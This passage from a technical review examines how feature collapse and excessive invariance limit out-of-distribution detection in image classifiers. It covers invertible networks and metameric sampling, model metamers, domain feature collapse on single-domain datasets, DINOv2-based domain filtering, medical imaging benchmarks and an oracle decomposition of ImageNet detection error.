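Both generations of the method remain in use. *probly* (2026), an uncertainty-estimation library, implements DUQ with its gradient penalty and DDU with spectral normalisation, and describes DDU's features as approximately bi-Lipschitz. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), recommends such methods when speed is critical and repeats the warning from Postels and colleagues that the methods' reliability depends on architecture and training. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an unsolved problem.

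Applied papers tend to omit these qualifications. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses SNGP to classify tumours from microscope slides and describes spectral normalisation as equivalent to requiring the bi-Lipschitz condition. According to Smith and colleagues' results, this is true only for networks that never reduce the dimension and keep L below 1. A reader deciding whether to trust the system on an unfamiliar slide could easily mistake spectral normalisation, a tuning aid, for proof that the network preserves distances.

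The problem takes a different form in transformers, which have taken over many of the uses convolutional networks had in 2020. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds an uncertainty-aware head to vision transformers and applies spectral normalisation to it. The paper states that this enforces only the upper bound, and only on the head. The method is therefore easy to attach to an existing model, but it omits the lower bound, which is the half of the condition that opposes collapse.

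Other work tries instead to guarantee the lower bound. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) constructs a network whose overall bi-Lipschitz constants the designer sets directly, without multiplying loose bounds layer by layer, and uses it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. This solves the problem of depth, but a network with fewer outputs than inputs still has no positive lower bound to set. A guarantee on whole images therefore requires carrying all 3,072 dimensions through to the features. Reversible networks do this, but the DUE paper had rejected them because they use too much memory and are difficult to train.

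## Invertible image classifiers: changing the picture without changing the output

A reversible network can run backwards, and it discards no information until its last step, which keeps only the class scores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used these properties to find out what a classifier's scores leave out. They combined the scores for one image with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a picture. Its content differed from the first image's, but its scores were exactly the same. They call this fault excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays constant under changes that alter the correct answer.

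### Swapping half of the output

The basic block of such a network splits its input into two parts, a and b, leaves a alone and adds some function of a to b:

(a, b) → (a, b + t(a))

The function t can be any neural network, because undoing the block only requires computing t(a) again and subtracting it. With t(a) = a², the input (2, 3) becomes (2, 7), and subtracting 2² = 4 from 7 recovers the 3. A stack of these blocks is a bijection F that turns an image of d numbers into a vector z of d numbers.

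Jacobsen and colleagues use C of these numbers as the logits, one per class, and call them z_s. The classification doesn't depend on the rest, which they call the nuisance variables z_n. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so z_n makes up over 99% of z. The network still classifies competently. Its top prediction is wrong for 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50.

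The swap itself, which they call metameric sampling, takes one line:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B)

(In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same.) Running F on x_met returns the same z_s, so the new image has exactly A's 1,000 logits. In the examples Jacobsen and colleagues show, the new image looks like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts. They did not test this with human viewers, but the change of content is obvious.

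### A perfect classifier that ignores a coordinate

They also tried a task in which a formula gives the correct answer. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radius 1 or 10, and its class is the radius. An invertible network trained on 500,000 points classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Metameric sampling nevertheless found directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on z_n, also classified every held-out point correctly and did not fail in those directions, so the network had kept the information that its prediction did not use.

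A hand-built classifier from the same paper shows that a classifier can score perfectly and still have this fault. It computes the length of the first 99 coordinates, ignores the last, and outputs "inner" if the result is below 5.5. For a point on the inner sphere whose last coordinate is 0.1, the length of the others is √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995, so the output is "inner". Changing the last coordinate to 9.95 makes the point's full length √(0.99 + 99.01) = 10, which puts it on the outer sphere, but the classifier still computes 0.995 and outputs "inner".

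Random test points almost never reveal this. The classifier gets an outer point wrong only if the absolute value of the point's last coordinate exceeds √(100 − 5.5²) = 8.35, and each coordinate on that sphere has a standard deviation of 1. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that the rule reaches perfect accuracy on millions of test points.

### Why cross-entropy leaves class information unused

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability they give to the correct class. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(y; z_s), the mutual information between the label y and the class scores. Because F loses nothing, the information that the image x holds about the label splits into two parts:

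I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that z_n adds once z_s is known. If z_s alone determines the label on the training data, this term is zero, so cross-entropy gives no reason to change anything, even if z_n contains a second, independent clue to the label.

Suppose that images of ten equally common digits each have an extra bright pixel whose position encodes the digit. The pixel alone provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which is all the information in the label. The network can record the pixel in z_s and the digit's shape in z_n. If the pixel then disappears, z_s no longer contains any information about the label.

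Jacobsen and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A ResNet made no errors on training images with the pixel code but misclassified 73.8% of test images without it. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one during testing. The test error was 87.8%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

### The independence cross-entropy loss

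Their remedy is to make z_n useless for predicting the label. They add a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from z_n, and train the two against each other:

loss = −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

Here p is the main classifier's probability for the correct label, and q is the nuisance classifier's. The nuisance classifier learns to raise the second term, while F learns to lower the whole sum. F can therefore lower the sum by removing class information from z_n, and since a bijection cannot destroy information, that information must move to z_s. A further term keeps training stable and pushes z_s and z_n towards independence.

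The paper proves that the class scores then keep all the label information in the image, even after the data change, if three assumptions hold:

- z_n has no information about the label in the training data.
- The change in the data does not give it any.
- Knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative about the label.

The first two make I(y; z_n) zero after the change, so I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n). By the third, this is at most I(y; z_s), and z_s cannot know more than x does, so the two are equal. (The theorem as printed equates I(y; z_s) with the information in the *training* images, which is more than the proof establishes, since the change may itself remove information.)

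On ordinary MNIST digits, the new loss left the test error about the same, 0.38% against 0.39%. Metameric sampling now changed only a digit's style. The nuisance classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, which Jacobsen and colleagues read as a sign that little class information remained in z_n. That reading seems too generous, because with ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality implies that 72% accuracy requires z_n to contain at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that specify the digit. The theorem's first assumption was therefore far from true in this experiment.

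The loss helped anyway:

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel code | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper emphasizes improvements of up to 38 points over the ResNet, but when the network was the same, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. All of these tests used digits, so they don't show whether the loss would work on ImageNet.

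### Which detectors the altered image gets past

Detectors that use only the logits, such as the maximum class probability and the energy score, must accept x_met if they accept image A, because the two images have the same logits. This is still true after training with the new loss, but where the loss works, x_met shows the same class as A, so accepting it is harmless.

A detector that reads all of z can distinguish images that give the same output, because no two images share the same z. For the MNIST network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, a simple detector could predict the label once from z_s and once from z_n, and flag the image if the two predictions disagree. Jacobsen and colleagues did not try this, but their error rates imply that it should work. On unaltered digits, the predictions disagree only when at least one is wrong, which happens at most 0.39% + 0.34% = 0.73% of the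 time. An image that combines two different digits would escape detection only if at least one prediction were wrong, which should be about as rare. Each half of z is ordinary by itself in such an image, and only the combination is unusual. A detector that scored the halves separately would therefore miss it, and a plain distance over 150,528 numbers could easily miss it too.

"All of z" also assumes that the computer can carry out the inversion. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that this can fail in networks whose blocks multiply b by a factor as well as adding to it. In one small example, each block multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Ten such blocks shrink a difference of 0.5 between two inputs to 0.00000000005, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the two values to the same number. They also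 tested Glow, an invertible network with blocks of this type, after training it on CIFAR-10. Inverting its output gave no infinite errors for CIFAR-10 images. Among out-of-distribution inputs, it gave infinite errors for 37.0% of texture photographs, 24.9% of photographs of places and every image of random noise, but for no house numbers. Purely additive blocks are more stable, and the ImageNet network of Jacobsen and colleagues used the multiplying kind only in the last of its four stages.

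### Ordinary networks, and images nobody constructed

An ordinary classifier has no inverse, but gradient descent can search for an image that produces chosen logits. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until its logits in a standard ResNet-152 approximately matched those of another image. As with the invertible classifier, the result still looked like the first image.

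Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, use a search like the one by Smith and colleagues, but steer it from a source image, say a goose, towards a target image, say a terrier. They keep only the network's confidence in "goose" steady, making a small correction at each step to keep it high. For a ResNet-50 and about 1,000 source images with five targets each, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of only 0.008 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from source to final image. Such high confidence would defeat the maximum-probability detector, but the search might not defeat the energy score, because it keeps only one class's confidence steady and not all the logits.

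These results are weaker evidence of lost information than the spheres are. The final image can be described as a complete change to the goose's content that left the network's output unchanged, or as a tiny change to the untouched terrier that altered the output too much, which is how adversarial examples are usually described. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that both descriptions can fit the same image, depending on the starting point. But the network distinguishes the untouched terrier from the goose, so it has not simply discarded the information that separates them.

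Constructed images also provide little evidence of how often such collisions occur in nature. Samples of x_met would follow the distribution of real images only if z_s and z_n were independent, but in a network trained with cross-entropy both can predict the class. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found near-collisions in existing image collections by searching for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The pairs have clear visual differences. However, they are not exact collisions, and a search for extreme pairs does not measure how common such pairs are.

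### Robust training can add invariance

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network is trained to give the same answer when an image undergoes small worst-case changes. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), this can make excessive invariance worse. The network is trained to ignore every change smaller than some size ε, measured by the difference in pixel values. If a change smaller than ε can turn a 3 into a 5, the network learns to ignore that too. If ε is small enough to rule that out, harmless changes larger than ε can still fool the network. A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard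 as solving the classification task. Distance-preserving networks have the same problem with pixel distance.

To test the argument, researchers altered MNIST digits within a fixed limit so that people would read a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. For one classifier, a mathematical proof guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer on 87% of test digits. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed a constant answer even where the answer should have changed.

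This finding concerns the classifier's final decision. For logits, the numbers behind that decision, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite: in adversarially trained networks, it is harder to find two images of different classes with nearly the same logits. A detector that uses logits might therefore benefit from the same training that makes the decisions too rigid.

### Model metamers and human judges

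*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test that works at any stage of a network. The method starts from random noise and adjusts it until its activations at a chosen stage almost match those of a natural image. The activations at all later stages then match too. People sort the resulting image, called a model metamer, into one of 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also discard, they should still recognise the object.

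For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from early stages well, but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so class labels and the cross-entropy argument above cannot fully explain this. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images.

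A detector that uses only late features would accept such a noise-like image if it accepts the photograph the image was made to match. Metamers from early stages mostly resemble the original, which suggests that those stages still hold the detail missing from later ones. This is consistent with the gains that Lee and colleagues obtained by combining layers. The matches are approximate, and a search that starts from noise may find noise-like images more readily than others. The method therefore shows that noise-like images can have nearly the same late features as a photograph, but not that most images with those features look like noise.

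Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers too, so much of the invariance seems specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It found that late-stage metamers of single networks stayed unrecognisable, while images matched to several networks at once could look natural. A second network with different invariances might therefore detect changes that the first one misses. Standard robustness benchmarks do not help in choosing a network, though. Among the 26 vision models Feather and colleagues compared, metamer recognition did not correlate significantly with accuracy on out-of-distribution images (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

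The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the search method. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of processing while roughly preserving the response of a single class unit. A generator trained on natural images keeps the results from turning into noise. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 much better than those from a standard one. When it maximised the difference at deeper stages, this advantage shrank. A network trained against another type of perturbation did not show this decline, at least when recognition was measured with other networks instead of people.

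*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of robust ImageNet classifiers with those of 60 people. Each of its 1,008 generated images made two of four classifiers confidently choose different classes, and people were asked which of the two classes they saw. The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, since exactly one classifier in each pair can match the person's choice, but one could have agreed with people much more often than the others, and none did. A more informative comparison used 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers with higher robustness scores were no closer to human judgement.

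## Classifiers trained on one kind of image that accept unrelated images

Most of the collisions in the previous section came from deliberate searches. A classifier trained only on microscope images of colon tissue can also fail on pictures not designed to fool it, such as handwritten digits or landscape photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trace this failure to the training data. If every training image shows stained tissue, that fact does not help predict the tissue type, so training does not reward the network for recording it. They call such a training set single-domain, and the resulting loss of information domain feature collapse.

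### The information bottleneck

Their argument uses the information bottleneck, a theory in which training makes a representation z of an image x keep whatever predicts the label y and drop the rest. Training then minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the mutual information between the image and the representation, and it penalizes all the information the representation keeps. The second term rewards information about the label. The constant β weights the reward relative to the penalty, and if β is above 1, the reward for keeping label information exceeds the penalty.

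The theorem splits each image into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which determine the domain, and assumes that the two are independent. It considers only representations that keep all the information about the label. These all have the same reward, so the best has the smallest first term. For an encoder without randomness, that term is the entropy of z, the average number of bits needed to specify it. Entropy is lowest when the encoder outputs one fixed vector per class. That vector depends only on the class, and therefore only on x_y, so I(x_d; z) = 0.

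Suppose there are four equally common tissue types, which take 2 bits to specify, and the stain is equally likely to be light or dark for every tissue type. An encoder that records both has a loss of 3 − 2β, while one that records only the tissue type has a loss of 2 − 2β. The bottleneck therefore drops the stain, along with everything else not needed to predict the label, including the magnification and the outline of each cell.

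### From the theorem to trained networks

Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they call the collapse inevitable. The independence assumption is doubtful for real images. For example, the shapes of glands help distinguish tissue from handwritten digits as well as one tissue from another, so an encoder that keeps them to classify tissue also keeps information about the domain.

Full compression is also doubtful, because cross-entropy does not penalize keeping extra information. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network classified ImageNet images competently even though its full output retained all the information in the input. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

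Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the training distribution, but a detector has to work outside it. A property that never varies in training, as in the first section's toy training set, has zero mutual information with the features even if they record it perfectly. An encoder that outputs both the class and the domain therefore meets the theorem's conclusion exactly, yet a detector using its features can flag every image from another domain.

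Something else must therefore make the network ignore the domain on unfamiliar images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. In its linear example, the label changes the image only along one direction, *a*, and the rest of the image is noise unrelated to the label. Weights on any other direction add to the penalty without improving the classification, so the best encoder has none. It therefore gives exactly the same features to a training image and an outside image that differs from it only in directions perpendicular to *a*. This is a better argument for collapse than the theorem because it applies to images outside the training set, but it holds only for a linear encoder at its optimum. The networks in the experiments are deep, and most started from weights already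 trained to distinguish many kinds of photograph.

For partial compression, the 2025 paper uses Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates. Take an equal mix of images from inside and outside the training domain, and let I be the number of bits that the features provide about which kind an image is. Any detector that uses those features has an error rate e satisfying

h(e) ≥ 1 − I, with h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

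If I is 0.1 bits, h(e) must be at least 0.9, so the error rate is at least 31.6%. A high error rate does not prove that the information is missing, because the inequality only sets a lower bound on the error.

### Eleven datasets and the colon results

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, a set of eleven single-domain image collections: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They trained three networks on each collection. Two were fine-tuned with cross-entropy: a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images alone. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a supervised contrastive loss, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar representations.

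Each training run left out a random third of the classes, whose images were used to test detection of new classes within the domain. The out-of-domain test used eight other collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random choices of the left-out classes. They tuned the detectors' settings on validation images from the training domain and from Tiny ImageNet, so the tuning drew on some out-of-domain images.

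Their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images, the reverse of the definition in earlier sections. The follow-up defines it this way, and the 2025 paper's remarks on false alarms imply the same definition. Random scores give 95% under either definition. The table shows results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 on colon tissue. The ReAct detector limits unusually large feature values before computing the logits.

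| Detector | Left-out colon classes | Chest X-rays | Handwritten digits | Textures | Average of all eight outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.1% | 3.3% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 3.1% | 41.1% | 98.5% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 41.0% | 45.7% | 74.2% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8% | 16.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.0% | 12.4% | 26.7% | 17.8% | 13.2% |

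To catch 95% of the outside images by softmax confidence, a laboratory would have to reject 53% of its ordinary colon images, averaged over the eight outside sets. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits, but the figure for digits is 38.2%. This is still poor, since anyone can tell a digit from a colon image at a glance. On texture photographs, softmax confidence did slightly worse than random scores.

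The paper also argues that the problem affects nearby domains, citing ReAct's 41.0% on chest X-rays. But softmax confidence and energy do better on chest X-rays than on any other outside set, at just over 3%. The satellite images are a stronger example, where softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 41.3% for unseen types of land use and 49.8% for non-satellite images.

### How much domain information survived

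All five detectors in the table use the same network. The Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours did well, needing to reject only about 13% of the colon images, so the network's features must have kept much of the information about the domain. The detectors that use logits failed to make good use of it.

Fano's inequality gives a rough lower bound on how much information the features carry about whether an image is from the colon. With an equal mix of colon and outside images, the Mahalanobis detector makes errors on (5% + 12.5%)/2 = 8.75% of images. Since h(0.0875) = 0.43, the features must carry at least 0.57 of the one available bit. The same calculation gives at least 0.13 bits from the softmax result and 0.04 from the energy result. All three bounds are valid, and the largest is the most informative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the mutual information,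 and that it may be high even when detection is poor. A separate classifier trained on labelled features, as in the study by Li and colleagues, would test more directly whether the features carry this information.

The 0.57 bits is an average, and the result varied greatly with the choice of left-out classes. In the follow-up, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 12.7% on colon tissue, with a spread of 14.2 points over the five runs, so some of these networks may have lost much more information than others. The starting weights also mattered. With the same distance, the fine-tuned DINOv2 network had an FPR@95 of only 0.3% on colon tissue, despite training on the same single domain, but 37.3% on food photographs.

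The follow-up replaces the claim of zero information with a geometric one, which it calls domain-sensitivity collapse. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on colon images nearly all their variation lies in about five directions. The averages of the six training classes can span at most five directions, and variation within classes makes up only 0.9% of the total, so neural collapse is almost complete. Outside images still stood out slightly in the suppressed directions. In 28 of 30 runs on the six datasets with severe collapse, their features had more energy there than the in-distribution features did. In the first section's terms, the domain is present with little weight. These directions have little effect on the head's output, which would explain why softmax confidence and the energy score perform poorly, while the Mahalanobis distance amplifies them.

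However, the severity of the collapse does not predict which datasets detectors do badly on. The follow-up measured severe collapse on colon and kidney tissue and only mild collapse on rocks. In the 2025 results, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 12.5% for colon tissue and 3.8% for kidney tissue, but 44.2% for rocks. Rocks are an imperfect comparison because the dataset is small and the network classified only about two thirds of its images correctly. Still, if collapse were the main cause, the error rate should have been higher for the tissue datasets than for rocks.

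*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports the opposite relationship, with better OOD detection in layers where neural collapse is stronger. Both findings can be right. When the training images of a class form a tight cluster, an outside image is easy to detect if it lands even a short distance away. Collapse does harm if outside images land on the clusters too. How often that happens depends on the network and the images, and it cannot be determined from the training data alone.

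### Filtering by domain in a second feature space

The remedy in the 2025 paper is a filter placed before the ordinary detector. It uses a frozen copy of DINOv2, which has never trained on the single-domain data and so has had no chance to forget other domains. The procedure, called domain filtering, has four steps:

1. Compute DINOv2 features for all the training images.
2. Measure each training image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
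3. Reject a new image if its own distance to the 50th nearest neighbour exceeds the threshold.
4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's features.

Across the ten datasets other than rocks, the filter lowered the ResNet-50's average out-of-domain FPR@95 with nearest neighbours from 25.8% to 2.5%. The average for left-out classes was almost unchanged, at 64.4% before and 64.3% after. The out-of-domain result improved in all five runs for every dataset and training scheme. DINOv2 alone had an even lower out-of-domain FPR@95, 0.9%, but its FPR@95 for left-out classes was 79.7%, so the second stage is still necessary.

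The filter can make detection worse. With the fine-tuned DINOv2 network as the classifier, adding it raised the average for left-out classes from 61.9% to 65.2%, and the figure for playing cards from 69.7% to 82.6%. The choice of second detector also matters more than it should. With the ResNet-50, the filter lowered the out-of-domain average for the Mahalanobis distance only from 16.2% to 11.8%, compared with 2.5% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis result should be almost as good, because the filter is supposed to reject outside images before the second detector scores them. The tested code may combine the two scores in a way that lets a large Mahalanobis distance outweigh the filter's decision.

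The filter's success shows that DINOv2's features separate the domains well. It does not show that the classifier's features had lost the distinction, though Yang and colleagues treat it as strong evidence for their theorem. The evidence for the filter as a practical remedy is stronger. One concern is that DINOv2 may have trained on pictures like those in the outside sets, most of which contain everyday photographs. Yang and colleagues used chest X-rays to check this, since they regard both X-rays and colon tissue as unfamiliar to DINOv2. Its features separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

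The follow-up proposes using DINOv2 only during training. The classifier learns its usual task and also learns to predict the part of DINOv2's features that remains after removing the directions that separate the classes. This trains the network to keep information that the labels do not require. Across eight datasets, including rocks, the Mahalanobis distance's FPR@95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for out-of-domain images and from 70.1% to 59.1% for left-out classes. The deployed system needs only one network, but it detects out-of-domain images less reliably than DINOv2 itself, which had an FPR@95 of 1.1% on them in the same tests.

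### Rocks and false alarms

On the rock dataset, the filter lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR@95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The main problem was the filter's threshold, not DINOv2's features, since nearest neighbours in those features alone had an FPR@95 of 6.6%. The dataset mixes close-ups of stone with landscape shots of rock formations, and one of its "marble" images shows a kitchen countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food, so many unrelated images fell below it.

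The follow-up lists 1,245 training images for rocks, so about a dozen are beyond the 99th percentile. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile excluded about a dozen more and cut the out-of-domain figure from 52.5% to 27.9%. A few mislabelled or atypical images can therefore disable the filter on a small dataset. An engineer could notice this by inspecting the training images with the largest distances, without using any outside images.

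A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. At the 99th percentile, the filter rejects about 1% of ordinary images regardless of the second detector's result, so a laboratory that processes 10,000 images a day would get about 100 false alarms from the filter alone. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would cut this to about 10, but the average out-of-domain FPR@95 over the ten other datasets rises from 2.5% to 7.7%. Lowering it to the 98th percentile would produce about 200 false alarms and reduce the average only to 2.2%. For a narrow and clean dataset, that small improvement hardly justifies the extra false alarms.

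### Tests in medical imaging

Such a filter suits medical systems because hospital scanners and microscopes produce highly uniform images, and a file can easily reach the wrong program. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical-AI company VUNO, tested a separate filter for photographs of the retina. The filter computes 39 hand-designed measurements from the image, such as how circular the visible area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a collection of decision trees. It had an AUROC of 1.000, as did a ResNet-18 trained for the same task. At the lowest resolution, the filter took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the ResNet.

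The result confirms that the domain can be easy to recognise when a model is trained to recognise it. Unlike domain filtering, the gate was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples of what to reject, including brain scans, chest X-rays and dental images. The non-retinal images in the external test set were skin lesions and endoscopy frames, two kinds also used in training, so the study does not show how the gate would handle a kind of image missing from its training data.

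Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, also gave their networks outside examples, but tested them on a wider range of images. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on colon tissue, skin lesions and retinas, with common classes up to 50 times as frequent as rare ones, and used everyday photographs from ImageNet as examples of what to reject. The table shows the FPR@95, as defined in earlier sections, for MS-COCO, a different collection of everyday photographs. Each figure is the share of those photographs accepted. MARVEL is the study's own method, and the other five are existing methods.

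| Training method | Colon tissue | Skin lesions | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 86.8% | 96.7% | 34.9% |
| PASCL | 10.7% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| EAT | 96.5% | 58.4% | 99.1% |
| PATT | 96.5% | 93.4% | 32.0% |
| COCL | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MARVEL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three of the six methods accepted most of the everyday photographs as colon tissue. The strict form of domain feature collapse cannot explain this, because training included more than one domain and directly rewarded the networks for recording which one an image came from. Anudeep and Sundaresan ran the competing methods themselves on unusually imbalanced data, so some of the worst figures may reflect poor tuning. COCL, MARVEL and EAT all reserve an output for outside images, but EAT did badly on all three datasets.

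The perfect scores did not extend to images more like the training data. The MARVEL network trained on colon tissue, which rejected every everyday photograph, accepted 18.9% of lung-tissue images with a different stain and 56.1% of cervical smear images. COCL accepted 42.9% and 65.0% of the same two sets. When the images came from classes of colon tissue left out of training, MARVEL accepted 83.9% and COCL 92.2%. Learning to reject everyday photographs evidently does little to help a network reject other microscope images, which a pathology laboratory is more likely to give it by mistake.

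Detectors that measure distance among the features have done well in other medical tests without any such training. On a scan benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours both had an area under the precision-recall curve of 100% for the most distant kinds of scan. For closer kinds, they scored 92.7% and 93.9%. As with colon tissue, they did much better than a detector that relied on the logits, in this case ReAct, which scored 49.1% on the closer kinds.

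Anudeep and Sundaresan did not test a filter based on a frozen encoder. Such a filter would also be limited, because the frozen encoder discards information too. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) examined five frozen encoders, including one trained on about 880,000 chest X-rays, and found that frozen embeddings discard signal from small lesions. A filter that uses such embeddings could easily distinguish a chest X-ray from a microscope slide and still accept an X-ray whose only unusual feature is a small lesion.

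## ImageNet classifiers: how much of the detection error lies in the features

The colon-tissue experiments didn't show how much of a detector's error comes from missing information and how much from a poor rule for using the information that is there. Li and colleagues tried to measure the two separately for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took features from two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), and used three sets of unfamiliar images. Textures contains close-ups of patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species. The hardest set, ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), contains images from a larger ImageNet collection whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes. These images resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs in style, so a detector has to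 recognize that the object itself is new.

Softmax confidence did badly on all three sets. Its average FPR@95 over 14 networks was 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. Larger networks did better, with FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD falling from 83.2% for ResNet-18 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on 142 million images.

Some of this failure would remain even with excellent features, because confidence reflects how strongly the network favours one label over the others. An ImageNet photograph that shows several labelled objects gets low confidence although it comes from the training distribution. Logit-based detectors separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures cause the opposite error, since the networks were as confident about them as about ordinary images. To find out how much detection the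 features allow, Li and colleagues needed a detector that did not depend on confidence.

### An oracle trained on the answers

They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both groups,

o(x) = w · f(x) + b

and measured its AUROC on features it had not seen. They call it an oracle because it learns from examples of the very set it has to detect, which a deployed detector does not have.

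They then computed the Mahalanobis distance twice, once with all the features and once with only the most useful directions in feature space. Writing A for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis detector splits into three parts:

1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

The first part of the detection error is the error that even the oracle makes, which Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features and call irreducible. The second part is the error added by irrelevant directions, and the third is the remainder. With invented values of 0.75 for all features, 0.87 for selected directions and 0.90 for the oracle, the total error of 0.25 would split into 0.10, 0.12 and 0.03.

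They selected directions by pooling the in-distribution and OOD features and applying principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Irrelevant directions also accounted for much of the error on iNaturalist and Textures, but on difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly.

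The first section's example with 512 Gaussian features shows why discarding directions can help so much. The anomaly added 25 to the squared distance, too little to stand out from ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 32. With only 32 directions, the standard deviation is 8, so the same anomaly raises the squared distance by 3.1 standard deviations, provided those directions include the one in which the image is unusual.

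The selection method is crude because a direction with high variance may not separate the two groups. A better method might gain more than 10 points. But choosing the best of four sizes by their AUROC on the OOD set slightly inflates the result.

### Directions that help on one dataset and hurt on another

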